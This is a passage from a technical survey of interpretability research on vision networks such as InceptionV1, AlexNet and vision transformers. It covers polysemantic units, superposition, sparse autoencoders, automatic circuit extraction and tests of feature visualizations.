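| mixed4b to mixed4c | Selected units; one similar example from Bozoukov | Three inputs of one unit |
| mixed4c to mixed4d | One example from Bozoukov | Outputs to three units |
| mixed4d to the category scores | No worked circuit | No worked circuit |

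The dog-head circuit comes closest to a continuous path. It runs from mixed3b, which also contains oriented fur detectors and crude detectors for very small heads, to mixed4c without skipping a layer. But its fourteen units are less than 1% of the 2,016 units in the four layers it spans. The essay describes only a few of the connections in any detail, all in the later steps.

The car circuit starts two layers after mixed3b, in mixed4b, where the wheel detector appears. Curve detectors contribute to shapes in mixed4a, such as the tilted circles of mixed4a:406. The wheel detector plausibly takes input from these circles, but the thread doesn't work through the weights between them, though they are easy to look up in the weight explorer. Windows have straight edges and corners, so the object boundary detectors in mixed3b might help to find them, but no published circuit connects the two.

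Neither circuit reaches the output, since four more Inception modules lie between mixed4c and the final layer. The essay doesn't identify the later units that are supposed to separate the car feature from the dog features again, although its explanation of superposition depends on them. Gorton has since used a sparse autoencoder to trace a circuit between mixed5a and mixed5b, but that circuit doesn't continue either of these two.

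Bozoukov attributes the shortage of circuits in the later layers to the number of polysemantic units there. For example, a researcher can trace the car circuit up to mixed4c by following one unit and its inputs. In mixed4d, the information about cars is spread over units labelled as dog detectors, so the researcher can no longer use the labels to decide which units to examine next.

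## Units with several meanings and sparse autoencoders

The unit mixed4e:55, one layer after the dog units that also carry information about cars, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its feature visualizations show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They don't show any property that cat faces and car fronts might share, such as two round spots side by side. Olah and colleagues conclude that the unit has several unrelated meanings, and they call such polysemantic units a major challenge for the study of circuits.

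If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, there are 25 possible connections between the meanings, but the network has only one kernel for all of them. A strong positive weight may exist because wheels help to detect cars, in which case the other 24 connections, such as one from wheels to dog ears, are side effects. A researcher can't tell from the weight which connections are side effects, and editing it changes all 25. Attribution on a single photograph helps a little, since a picture of a cat probably involves only the cat meanings, but it explains the unit's behavior only on that photograph.

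Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could either "unfold" a trained network into one with pure features or train networks without polysemantic units. Most later work on InceptionV1 has taken the first approach.

### Three features in two units

Superposition may explain these units. If each feature is represented by a direction that involves several units, a layer can store more features than it has units. A layer of n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, an error called interference.

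The smallest example has three features and two units, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

cat faces: (0.87, 0.5)

car fronts: (−0.87, 0.5)

cat legs: (0, −1)

Each pair gives the activations of the two units when only that feature is present, with strength 1 (0.87 is √3/2, rounded). The second unit activates for both cat faces and car fronts, so it is polysemantic.

To read a feature back, one multiplies the two activations by the entries of the feature's direction and adds the products. When only a cat's face is present, the reading for cat faces is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The reading for car fronts is −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, although the image contains no car. The reading for cat legs is also −0.5. A ReLU sets both false readings to zero.

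| Features present | Activations of the two units | Readings: faces, cars, legs | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.87, 0.5 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat face and car front | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly. Two active together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. Superposition therefore causes little error only if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together in the same place. Cat faces and car fronts rarely occur together. Cat faces and cat legs are a less obvious pair to combine because they often appear in the same photograph, though perhaps at different positions on the grid.

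Unlike the example, a real layer has no negative activations after the ReLU, so the directions can't spread all the way round a circle unless a constant shifts them. Two directions with no negative entries can only interfere positively, so a detector in the next layer needs a negative bias to keep the interference from activating it.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

If features are directions, they have to be found among infinitely many candidates. A sparse autoencoder searches for a set of directions that can reconstruct a layer's activations using only a few at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, including Olah, used one in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. A year later, Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1, the network in which Olah had first encountered units with several meanings.

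The autoencoder has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give the general form, which with a ReLU is:

f = ReLU(W_e · a + b_e)

â = W_d · f + b_d

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_j f_j

Here a is the list of activations at one position in the image, f is a longer list of feature strengths, and â is the reconstruction. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. The loss L adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on active features, and λ sets the balance between them. In the example above, the last column of the table comes from an encoder that has no biases and whose rows are the three directions.

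The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. For a single feature with strength 1 and a direction of length 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimated strength is 0.9 instead of 1, which leaves some error even when the direction is exactly right. Training could also shrink the penalty by making f tiny and the direction very long. Gorton prevented this by multiplying each feature's strength by the length of its direction before applying the penalty.

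Training uses no labels. Researchers still have to look at each feature afterwards and decide what it means, as they do for units.

### Gorton's study of early vision

Gorton trained one autoencoder for each of the five layers that the Clarity team had surveyed. Each feature count in the table is the number of units multiplied by her expansion factor.

| Layer | Part used | Units | Expansion factor | Features | λ |
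|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | whole layer | 64 | 2 | 128 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| conv2d1 | whole layer | 64 | 4 | 256 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| conv2d2 | whole layer | 192 | 4 | 768 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3a | 3×3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3b | 5×5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

She sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph and trained each autoencoder on 5 billion activations, counting repeats. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so she chose positions with probability proportional to their activation.

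The survey had left conv2d1:44 without a category. Gorton's autoencoder splits it into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabors. Feature 196 responds fairly cleanly to a brightness gradient, and conv2d1:44 is the unit most involved in this feature. Mixed3b:376 responds most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary detector and one for fur, both with the same orientation.

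The paper's title refers to the curve features that fill gaps between the orientations of the ten curve units in mixed3b. The layer therefore carries information about the missing orientations, but only in combinations of units. Other features closely match the known units. Gorton plots a subset of the new detectors and doesn't give a total.

The unit mixed3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. It contributes mainly to three autoencoder features. Two of them each detect one of the curves, and the third responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with higher values of λ. Each time, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while those of the single-curve features rose.

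This fits her suspicion, and the arithmetic of the penalty makes it somewhat more convincing. If the two curves usually appeared together, one combined feature would incur a smaller penalty than two separate ones. For two directions at right angles, each with strength 1, the combined feature has a strength of √2, or about 1.41, while the separate strengths add up to 2. A higher λ should then have strengthened the double-curve feature, but the feature weakened, which suggests that the two curves mostly occur separately. This result concerns only the best description of the activations, so later layers might still use the pair as a unit. Finding out would require examining those layers' weights.

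Gorton judged whether a feature was interpretable by looking at its feature visualization and at photographs. She divided the range from zero to the feature's maximum activation into ten equal intervals and drew photographs at random from each, because the strongest examples alone can make a feature look more selective than it is. For curves, she also used the drawn stimuli. She judged all other features by her own reading alone, without blind labelling or a score, and she selected the examples herself. She calls the paper a "very early report" and says she expects the examples to be representative, but she doesn't try to show this systematically.

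### How many curve features there are

The number of missing curve detectors probably depends on the autoencoder used to find them. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle. Each one divided the circle into arcs among its features, and finer divisions slightly reduced the loss. A larger autoencoder may therefore find more curve detectors in the same layer without revealing anything new about curves. This is consistent with the work of Fel and colleagues, who recovered a continuous curve manifold with a single block of directions.

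Splitting up a circle can also use up features that the autoencoder needs elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold represented by n features is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the autoencoder lowers its loss more by continuing to divide common manifolds than by representing rarer features, and the number of distinct features it finds grows more slowly than its size. In one simulation with a single such manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct ones.

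Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way. Their own experiments give the best reason for doubt. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be strong or weak, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension, which would be four for a flat circle. The curve manifold also contains higher-frequency waves that extend into further dimensions, and the researchers say they are unsure what effect such waves have.

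They also trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on InceptionV1's mixed3b layer. A meaningful fraction of the features pointed in nearly the same direction as their nearest neighbour. This could mean that the autoencoder had divided up manifolds or that it had learned duplicates. The penalty does little to discourage duplicates, because it is the same for two copies at half strength as for one at full strength.

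Fel and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They added together points from circles, spheres and other shapes, then measured how much of each shape's variance each method recovered. Their blocks of directions recovered 93–97%, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. The comparison was likely to favour the blocks because the data was generated according to the assumption behind them, but it does show how a sparse autoencoder performs if that assumption is right.

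### Why related features share a branch

Gorton limited two of her autoencoders to single branches because she expected each feature to stay within the branch whose kernel size suited it best. Articles in the Circuits thread had already reported whole families in one branch of mixed3a and mixed3b. According to *Branch Specialization*, the earliest known case is AlexNet, whose designers split the first two layers in half to train the network on two graphics processors. One half learned black-and-white Gabor filters and the other learned low-frequency colour detectors.

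The same division reappears when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the early layers of other networks, or train on photographs of places. The proposed feedback loop within a branch explains why it would specialize, but not why it would specialize in the same thing each time. The team suggests that networks without branches already contain groups of features, with few strong connections between the groups, and that branches form around them. The colour and frequency patterns the team had found in the weights between unbranched layers fit this idea. If it is right, a network with more branches should separate frequencies as well as colour. The team built a small network with four branches in its first layer, and they specialized in high-frequency black and white, mid-frequency mostly black and white, mid-frequency colour, and low-frequency colour.

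That is one small network, and the pattern is harder to see elsewhere. In AlexNet's later layers, the team found only dozens of small clusters and couldn't be confident they were more than noise. In InceptionV1, the team thought the 5×5 branch of mixed4a specialized in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but it had no full list of that layer's features to count.

Bozoukov took up the question for mixed4a to mixed4e. He used k-sparse autoencoders, which replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features:

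f = TopK(W_e · (a − b_d) + b_e)

â = W_d · f + b_d

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Bozoukov chose k = 32 for every layer and 16 features per unit, which gives 8,192 features for mixed4b. The loss is only the reconstruction error, with no penalty that would shrink the active features. He also made the decoder the transpose of the encoder to reduce the number of dead features, which never fire. In one language-model autoencoder he cites, 22 million of the 34 million features were dead. He trained each autoencoder on about a billion activations, taken from the ten positions in each photograph with the largest overall activity.

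Bozoukov's features support the team's guess about mixed4a. In mixed4c, the 5×5 branch combines animal poses like those in mixed4b with more general animal features. In mixed4d and mixed4e, its features seem specific to species. Colour features in mixed4d are mostly in the 1×1 branch. Bozoukov concludes that branches with the same kernel size tend to specialize in similar things from layer to layer, but he supports this with examples rather than a full list of features.

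Bozoukov's measure of concentration is also ambiguous. He reports the share of a feature's norm that comes from one branch's units, but doesn't specify whether this is a ratio of L2 norms or of squared norms. In mixed4d, most animal-part features have a share between 0.4 and 0.6 in the 5×5 branch, which contains 64 of the layer's 528 units, or 12%. If he used L2 norms, a feature spread evenly over all units would score √0.12, or about 0.35, so 0.4 would indicate very little concentration. If he used squared norms, an even spread would score 0.12, and 0.4 would indicate strong concentration.

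Gorton revised her assumption after training an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b. The most concentrated features had about 80% of their positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and curve detectors were disproportionately common among them. Other features had almost no positive weight there, and many were spread over several branches. Preliminary results for mixed4e looked similar, while in mixed5b most features were more widely distributed. The features she found in single branches remain valid descriptions of those branches, but training on one branch at a time may not reveal features that span several. Bozoukov therefore trained on whole layers from the start.

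### Circuits between autoencoder features

Once features replace units as the nodes of a circuit, the edges have to change as well. Olah and colleagues' formula for the weight between two directions still applies. The natural choice is to take the earlier feature's direction from the decoder, which describes the activity that goes with the feature, and the later one's from the encoder, which describes how to detect it:

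V[dx,dy,i,j] = Σ_p Σ_q D[p,i] · W[dx,dy,p,q] · E[j,q]

D[p,i] is the entry for unit p in the direction of earlier feature i, W contains the expanded weights between the layers, and E[j,q] is the encoder's weight from unit q to later feature j. The result is again a small kernel that one can read as a map.

The example of three features in two units shows the benefit of this. Suppose a later unit has weights of 0.87 and 0.5 from the two units. The second unit responds to both cat faces and car fronts, so the weight of 0.5 could be for detecting either. Multiplying the weights by the features' directions gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 for cat faces, −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5 for car fronts, and −0.5 for cat legs, so the later unit is a cat-face detector. The two negative values are interference, but from the weights alone they look the same as inhibition that helps the network.

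The formula still ignores the ReLUs in the bottleneck and after the later units. Using features instead of units also produces far more kernels to look through. There are 262,144 kernels between the 512 units of mixed4b and the 512 of mixed4c, and about 67 million between Bozoukov's features for the same two layers. Most may be negligible, but a researcher has to find the ones that are not.

Reconstruction error adds a difficulty that circuits of units don't have. The real activations are a = â + ε, where ε is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The next layer receives

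W · a = W · â + W · ε

and a diagram of features shows only the W · â part. A small ε can still matter if the next layer has large weights in that direction, and it may contain exactly the rare features that the autoencoder had no room for. One could measure the damage by replacing a with â and checking how much accuracy InceptionV1 loses. Neither Gorton's study of early vision nor Bozoukov's reports such a test.

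Bozoukov describes a chain of animal features but provides no kernels to compare with those of the dog-head circuit. Fel and colleagues studied the activations of the curve detectors, not the weights that build them. None of these studies retraces a circuit from the original thread using autoencoder features as nodes.

The car circuit would be a good candidate for testing superposition with a sparse autoencoder. If mixed4d stores a car feature across several dog units, an autoencoder trained on that layer should recover that feature as a single direction, and the kernel from mixed4c:447 to it should be strongly positive.

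## Extracting circuits automatically

Even a network with few layers can have too many connections to trace by hand, without the extra features of a sparse autoencoder. AlexNet has only five convolutional layers, but unit conv3:56 in the third depends on 12,864 kernels between itself and the pixels.

Hand tracing also leaves it unclear how much a circuit explains, such as how much of the car unit's behavior its three named inputs account for. In *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez point out that even if the three inputs do explain the unit, a researcher still has to explain each of them, then their inputs, and so on back to the pixels.

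Automatic methods select a circuit's connections by a rule instead of leaving the choice to the researcher. The researcher still supplies a target, such as a unit, a category or photographs of a concept. The program returns a set of units or connections, which researchers then test by removing either that set or the rest of the network.

### Pruning kernels around one unit

Pruning means removing weights from a network, usually to make it smaller or faster. Hamblin and colleagues use it to isolate the part of a network that computes one unit. Given a target unit and a set of images, they look for a circuit C of at most κ kernels that changes the unit's activation f as little as possible:

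Δf = Σ_x |f(x) − f_C(x)|

Here f_C(x) is the activation on image x with every kernel outside C set to zero. The remaining kernels keep their trained values, because retraining them could build a new circuit instead of revealing the existing one.

Trying every possible circuit is out of the question. There are about 4 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 kernels from 12,864. The program therefore gives each kernel a saliency score, which estimates how much f would change without that kernel, and keeps the κ kernels with the highest scores. Hamblin and colleagues compared three ways of scoring:

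- ActGrad takes the contribution a that a kernel makes at each position, multiplies it by the gradient of f with respect to a, and averages the absolute values.
- SNIP does the same calculation with the kernel's weights instead of its contributions.
- FORCE repeats SNIP ten times and removes more kernels each time, since a kernel's importance may change once others have gone.

ActGrad can rank kernels differently than weight size does. In an invented example, kernel A has a weight of 0.8 and its input unit has an average activation of 0.1 on the chosen images, so it contributes 0.08. Kernel B has a weight of 0.2 and an average input of 2, so it contributes 0.4. If both feed the target directly, the gradient is 1 and ActGrad ranks B well above A. If B instead reaches the target through another unit, with a weight of 0.05, its score falls to 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The score depends on the images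 and on everything between the kernel and the target. ActGrad also takes absolute values before summing over the images, so opposite influences on different images don't cancel as they do in expanded weights.

The researchers tested the scores on AlexNet, VGG11, InceptionV1, ResNet18 and a second AlexNet, which they had trained further to push many kernels towards zero. In each network they chose 60 random units from the third convolutional layer onwards and scored the kernels on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels that lead to each unit, and measured the correlation between the unit's original responses and the circuit's. The three scores performed about equally well, though ActGrad did slightly better in some cases, and all three did better than weight size alone.

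Some units can be reduced to much smaller circuits than others. In the further-trained AlexNet, all 896 units of the last three convolutional layers had responses that correlated above 0.99 with their original responses when only half of their kernels were kept. Training had already reduced about 40% of the kernels in those layers to almost nothing, which makes this result less impressive. With 20% of the kernels or fewer, some units were still well preserved and others were not. Correlation is also a lenient measure, since a circuit whose responses are all ten times too weak can still have a correlation of 1.

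For conv3:56, 13 kernels were enough to produce responses highly correlated with the original ones. The whole circuit, traced back to the pixels, fits in one diagram. Its strongest path appears to detect a magenta dot to the right of the centre, whereas the unit's ordinary feature visualization had suggested something far more complex.

Such tiny circuits are exceptions. When the researchers kept only 0.1% of the kernels, about 81% of the circuits no longer had any path from the pixels to the target, compared with about 6% when they kept 1%. Rescaling the scores within each layer also changes which kernels survive. Circuits based on the plain scores kept almost all kernels in AlexNet's first layer, while those based on rescaled scores kept only about 35–60%. Rescaling improved the result for some units and worsened it for others, so the method doesn't identify a single correct circuit.

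### Circuits for particular images

Because the scores depend on the images, the same method can isolate the part of a circuit that responds to one kind of picture. Researchers can use this to test polysemantic units. If a unit responds to cats and cars because of a hidden property they share, the same kernels should produce both responses. If the unit combines two separate features, researchers should be able to remove one response and keep the other.

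Hamblin and colleagues tried this on conv5:9 in the further-trained AlexNet, which responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned one circuit to preserve the response to terriers and another to preserve the response to cylinders. As they removed more kernels, each circuit stopped responding to the other category well before it stopped responding to its own. The two circuits used largely the same kernels in the first layer and different ones after that. As a control, they split a mixed set of terriers and cylinders at random and extracted a circuit for each half, and those two circuits were nearly the same.

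This is good evidence that conv5:9 has two meanings. A unit that responds to monkey faces and written text gave similar results. But the researchers had searched for units whose strongest images produced clearly separate patterns of activity in the layer, so these cases don't show how many polysemantic units would separate as cleanly.

Pruning can also isolate the circuits that inhibit a unit. The unit conv4:53, which detects arcs at each rotation with separate kernels, responds negatively to right-angled corners. Circuits that preserved this inhibition for differently rotated corners shared less than 10% of their kernels. The unit therefore seems to have connections that keep it from responding to squares as if they were circles, much as the curve detectors in mixed3b have negative weights from opposite curves.

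### From example images to a concept's units

The pruning method starts from a unit that someone has already chosen. Cross-Layer Attribution, a method from Rajaram and colleagues, selects the units automatically. It takes a few photographs of a concept, a list of layers and a number k, and returns k units in each layer.

For every pair of units in successive layers, the program calculates

A(m,n) = |a_m| · ∂‖a_n‖ / ∂a_m

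and averages it over the images. Here a_m is the activation of the earlier unit and ‖a_n‖ is the overall size of the later unit's activation map. A connection scores highly if the earlier unit is active on these images and a small increase in its activity would raise the later unit's.

To build the circuit, the program picks the k units in the first layer with the highest total scores towards the whole second layer. In each following layer, it picks the k units with the strongest connections from those already chosen. It then goes back and forth through the layers, reselecting units until the selection stops changing.

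Rajaram and colleagues ran the program on InceptionV1 with k = 5, using 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. It returned 15 units in mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d, including all four units of the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand. If the program had picked five units at random in mixed4b and five in mixed4c, the chance of including all four would be about one in 230 million. The two methods aren't fully independent, because the gradients depend on the same weights that Olah and colleagues read, but the photographs could still have led the program to other units instead.

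The output is less detailed than the hand-made diagram. Each connection is a single number, so the output doesn't show that the car unit responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The program also returns exactly five units per layer, whether the network uses two or fifty for the concept. Rajaram and colleagues call this fixed shape the method's main limitation. The choice of k otherwise matters little, since circuits for neighbouring values of k overlapped by at least 85%.

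### Removing a concept

To find out whether such circuits affect the network's answers, Rajaram and colleagues created CatFish, a data set in which each image contains two small photographs from different ImageNet categories on a plain background. The right answer names both, as in "tabby-pajama". They retrained InceptionV1 on 20 pairs drawn from ten categories. The network could solve the task by detecting each half separately, and the researchers knew in advance which concepts to look for.

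They extracted a circuit for each concept from 25 images, such as images with two tabby cats. To block a circuit, they set the units in the circuit's first layer to zero and calculated the next layer from the result. In that next layer, they restored the normal activations of all units outside the circuit, so only the connections inside the circuit were affected. The rest of the network ran as usual.

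Blocking the tabby circuit reduced accuracy on pairs that contained a tabby and slightly raised accuracy on the other pairs. Blocking the most active units had a smaller effect, and blocking random units had almost none. When shown a sports car and a loafer with the sports-car circuit blocked, the network gave roughly equal probability to every pair that contained a loafer, apparently because it could still detect the loafer but not the car.

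The circuits for whole pairs also combined the circuits for their parts. Most units in the tabby-pajama circuit came from the tabby or pajama circuit, and the tabby-pajama and tabby-joystick circuits shared five units across three layers. This is a clear case of composition, but the researchers designed the task to require it. In ordinary photographs, a car's parts usually appear together, so a network has less need to represent them separately.

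A further test used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and is easily misled by written words in an image. The images showed red and green traffic lights with the name of the wrong colour written over them. Removing a circuit for text raised CLIP's accuracy from 3% to 87% and required pruning only 6% of the edges in one layer. This result comes from a search over several layers and circuit widths, so a typical setting would presumably do less well.

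### Circuits for whole categories

Other researchers start at the network's output and ask how many of its connections it needs to recognize a single category. Two short reports from Harvard in 2025 address this question for AlexNet's 1,000 categories, and their results look very different.

Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, scored each connection by multiplying its activity by the gradient of the category's output, much as ActGrad does. They removed the lowest-scoring connections, starting in the fully connected layers at the end of the network and then moving to the convolutional layers, and stopped when performance fell below a threshold.

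Their measure of performance is circuit substitution accuracy (CSA). The pruned circuit supplies the output for one category, while the full network supplies the other 999. CSA is then

CSA = H − F

where H is how often the network correctly chooses the category and F is how often it chooses the category when the object is absent. Pruning can shift all of a circuit's outputs up or down, so Andrade and Konkle also adjusted the bias of the category's output to maximize CSA.

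On new images, the circuits had an average CSA of 47.5%, or 90.9% of the full network's average accuracy of 52.3%. Their average sparsity was 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points. Hamblin and colleagues, whose method this extends, use "sparsity" for the share of kernels that remain, but the word more often means the share removed. Andrade and Konkle don't specify which they mean, so the average circuit could contain about 45% or 55% of the kernels.

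Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) report in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* that a median of only 5.0% of the connections is enough to reach 85% of the unpruned CSA. Their conference abstract gives little detail on the procedure, so the difference between 5% and roughly half can only be partly explained.

The two figures measure different things. The 5.0% is the size at which a typical circuit reaches a fixed, somewhat lower target. The 45.3% is an average over circuits that ended up at about 91%, and a few large circuits raise an average more than a median. The order of pruning may explain more of the difference. Andrade and Konkle pruned the fully connected layers until they reached the threshold, which probably left little room for further losses in the convolutional layers. A procedure that ranks all connections together could remove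 many more before reaching the same loss.

The abstract also reports that CSA rises at first as connections are removed, peaking at a median of 188% of the baseline with 13.3% of the connections left. Andrade and colleagues suggest that competing pathways in the full network inhibit one another, and that pruning removes this interference for the category.

The abstract doesn't rule out a less interesting explanation for the gain, which is that the circuit's output is simply too high. CSA would count this as an improvement. Suppose that a test contains 30 images of each category, and that a circuit correctly labels 29 of its own 30 but also assigns its category to 1% of the other 29,970. If F is the share of those other images that it mislabels, CSA is an excellent 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96. Yet about 300 of the 329 images assigned to the category don't belong there. Raising the unpruned output in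 the same way, by adjusting its bias, would show how much of the gain comes from pruning.

In both reports, some categories have almost separate circuits, while others share most of their connections. The overlap reported in the abstract ranges from under 1% to over 99%.

### Linking concepts instead of units

A circuit of units is hard to label if its units have several meanings. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) therefore uses groups of similar activations as nodes. The method takes 50 images of a category, divides each into regions where a given layer's activations are similar, then clusters the regions from all the images. Each cluster is a concept that a person can inspect by looking at its regions.

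To link an earlier concept to a later one, the program takes the later concept's regions and shifts their activations in the earlier layer slightly towards the earlier concept. The strength of the link is the share of regions for which this shift brings the later layer's activation closer to the centre of the later concept's cluster. A strength of 1 means that the shift does this for every region, though possibly only by a tiny amount.

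One example is GoogLeNet's category "jay". In mixed5b, the program found one concept for blue jays, one for other jays and two for backgrounds. The bird concepts drew on bird parts, branches and leaves in mixed4c, whereas the background concepts drew only on branches and leaves. The bird parts drew on colours and smaller parts in an early convolutional layer. Unlike the hand-traced circuits for dogs and cars, this one reaches the category score, but it skips most of the layers.

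Kowal and colleagues tested the method on five other networks. Suppressing the concepts reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions, and concepts with stronger paths to the output tended to produce higher category scores. In the last layer, the networks typically used about two concepts per category, one for the object and one for its background. Analyzing four layers took 15 minutes on average, and analyzing all layers took 36 hours.

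Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, return to single units but extract many circuits from one image. Each circuit starts from a unit whose activation on this image is in its top 1% across the data set. The program sets that unit to zero and measures how much each unit in the next layer drops. It keeps a connection if the drop is unusually large and if the two units also share enough of their most activating images:

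overlap = |T_m ∩ T_n| / |T_m|

T_m and T_n are the sets of images that most activate the earlier and later units, respectively. The program then repeats the procedure from each new unit. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits in ResNet50, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

When Kwon and colleagues removed the circuits for an image, the category's score fell by an average of 8.6 across four convolutional networks. Removing the same number of random units lowered it by 2.35, and removing units outside the circuits by 1.74. In a separate test that removed connections in order of strength, the method of Rajaram and colleagues had a slightly larger effect than theirs. Kwon and colleagues also asked 33 people to judge the circuits. The participants rated the circuits' relevance to the image at 3.65 out of 5, and over 90% found the connections appropriate.

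These ratings measure whether a circuit makes sense to people, and the selection rule favours circuits that do. Two units that share their top images will usually look alike, so a typical circuit refines one feature, from blue tones to blue scales to blue decorations, more than it combines different ones. The program also ignores every connection that lowers the later unit's activity, so it would miss the inhibition that stops the car unit from responding to a jumble of wheels and windows.

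### Faithfulness in vision transformers

Recent work has moved to vision transformers, where information can pass between any two patches of the image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Starting from the category score, the method picks the k most important features in the last layer, then the k features in the preceding layer that are most important to those, and so on back to the first layer. It averages each feature over all patches, which keeps the circuits small but discards the feature's location in the image.

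In one circuit, green features in the early layers combine with features for round shapes and round fruits, and a feature specific to Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9. Another circuit closely resembles the hand-traced curve circuit in InceptionV1. Colour contrast features form a line detector, lines form a curve detector, and lines and curves together form a detector for upper arcs. This resemblance is independent support for the hand-traced circuit, because it was found in a very different kind of network and nobody chose the connections.

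The study scores its circuits in three ways. Faithfulness measures how much of the network's behaviour remains when only the circuit is working:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the score of the correct category, C is the circuit, G is the full network, and ∅ is the network with no features working. The second measure applies the same formula to the network without the circuit to show how much is lost. The third, called causality, measures how much later features in the circuit weaken when the earlier ones are removed. The table gives the results for a standard vision transformer, averaged over circuit sizes.

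| Circuit | Faithfulness | Loss without the circuit | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 78.1% | 35.6% |
| Selected units | 61.4% | 94.2% | not measured |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 99.6% | 54.5% |

The loss is large even for random features, so a large loss alone is weak evidence for a circuit. Causality separates the selected features from random ones less clearly than faithfulness does. A circuit can therefore give the right answer even when its internal links are only partly correct.

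Keeping only a circuit and removing only that circuit can also give opposite results. If either of two pathways is enough to recognize a dog, each is faithful alone, but removing just one does no harm. If the network needs both, neither is faithful alone, and the network can't recognize the dog when either is removed.

The value that replaces a removed activation also matters. Rajaram et al. and Kwon et al. use zero, which isn't always neutral. The black-and-white detectors in mixed3a fire unless colour units inhibit them, so setting the colour units to zero would make them fire on a colourful photograph. The residual replacement model uses each feature's median value instead.

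Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, take replacement values from a copy of the photograph in which a program has painted over the object. Their circuits consist of connections between a transformer's attention heads, which move information between patches, and its MLP blocks, which process each patch separately. Their method tests each connection in turn and removes it if the category score hardly changes. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, under 10% of the connections were enough for nearly full accuracy.

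The other 90% of connections still carried activations from the painted-over photograph, including its background. The result therefore shows that a few connections can supply the information the network needs about the object, but not that they could classify the photograph alone. These circuits also don't show what any component detects, so they can't be read as a sequence of parts and wholes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines automatic tracing with readable features, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the program's graph.

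When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the extraction for the same category, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 60–80%. They attribute this to redundancy, since several partly different circuits can do the same job, and suggest treating the output as a sample from many plausible circuits. Some of the variation could also come from the choice of images or the order in which the program tries the connections. Either way, a connection that appears in every run is a safer basis for an explanation than one that appears once.

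## How far feature visualizations and large weights can be trusted

Automatic extraction can show that a set of units matters to a network, but people still name those units by looking at pictures. Tracing circuits by hand relies on the assumptions that such pictures lead to the right labels and that the largest weights account for most of a unit's behavior. Later experiments have tested both assumptions, partly on InceptionV1.

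### Predicting a unit's response from pictures

If a feature visualization shows what a unit detects, someone who has seen it should be able to guess which photographs activate the unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on units from many layers and all four branches of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more. These came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible.

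Ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials when shown images made by the method from *Feature Visualization*, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs as examples, they chose correctly in 92% of trials, answered 3.7 seconds faster on average and felt more confident. Without any examples, they were close to chance. A second experiment with 23 participants found a wider gap between the two kinds of example, with 72% correct for the synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did not score significantly higher on units picked for their clear visualizations than on random ones, which weakens the suspicion that published pictures show only unusually clear units.

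Photographs had an advantage here because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should tell people how a unit behaves on natural images. That is a fair standard for predicting a unit's response, but explaining a circuit also requires knowing what causes the response. For example, someone who mistook mixed3b:379 for a clock detector would still often pick the right photograph.

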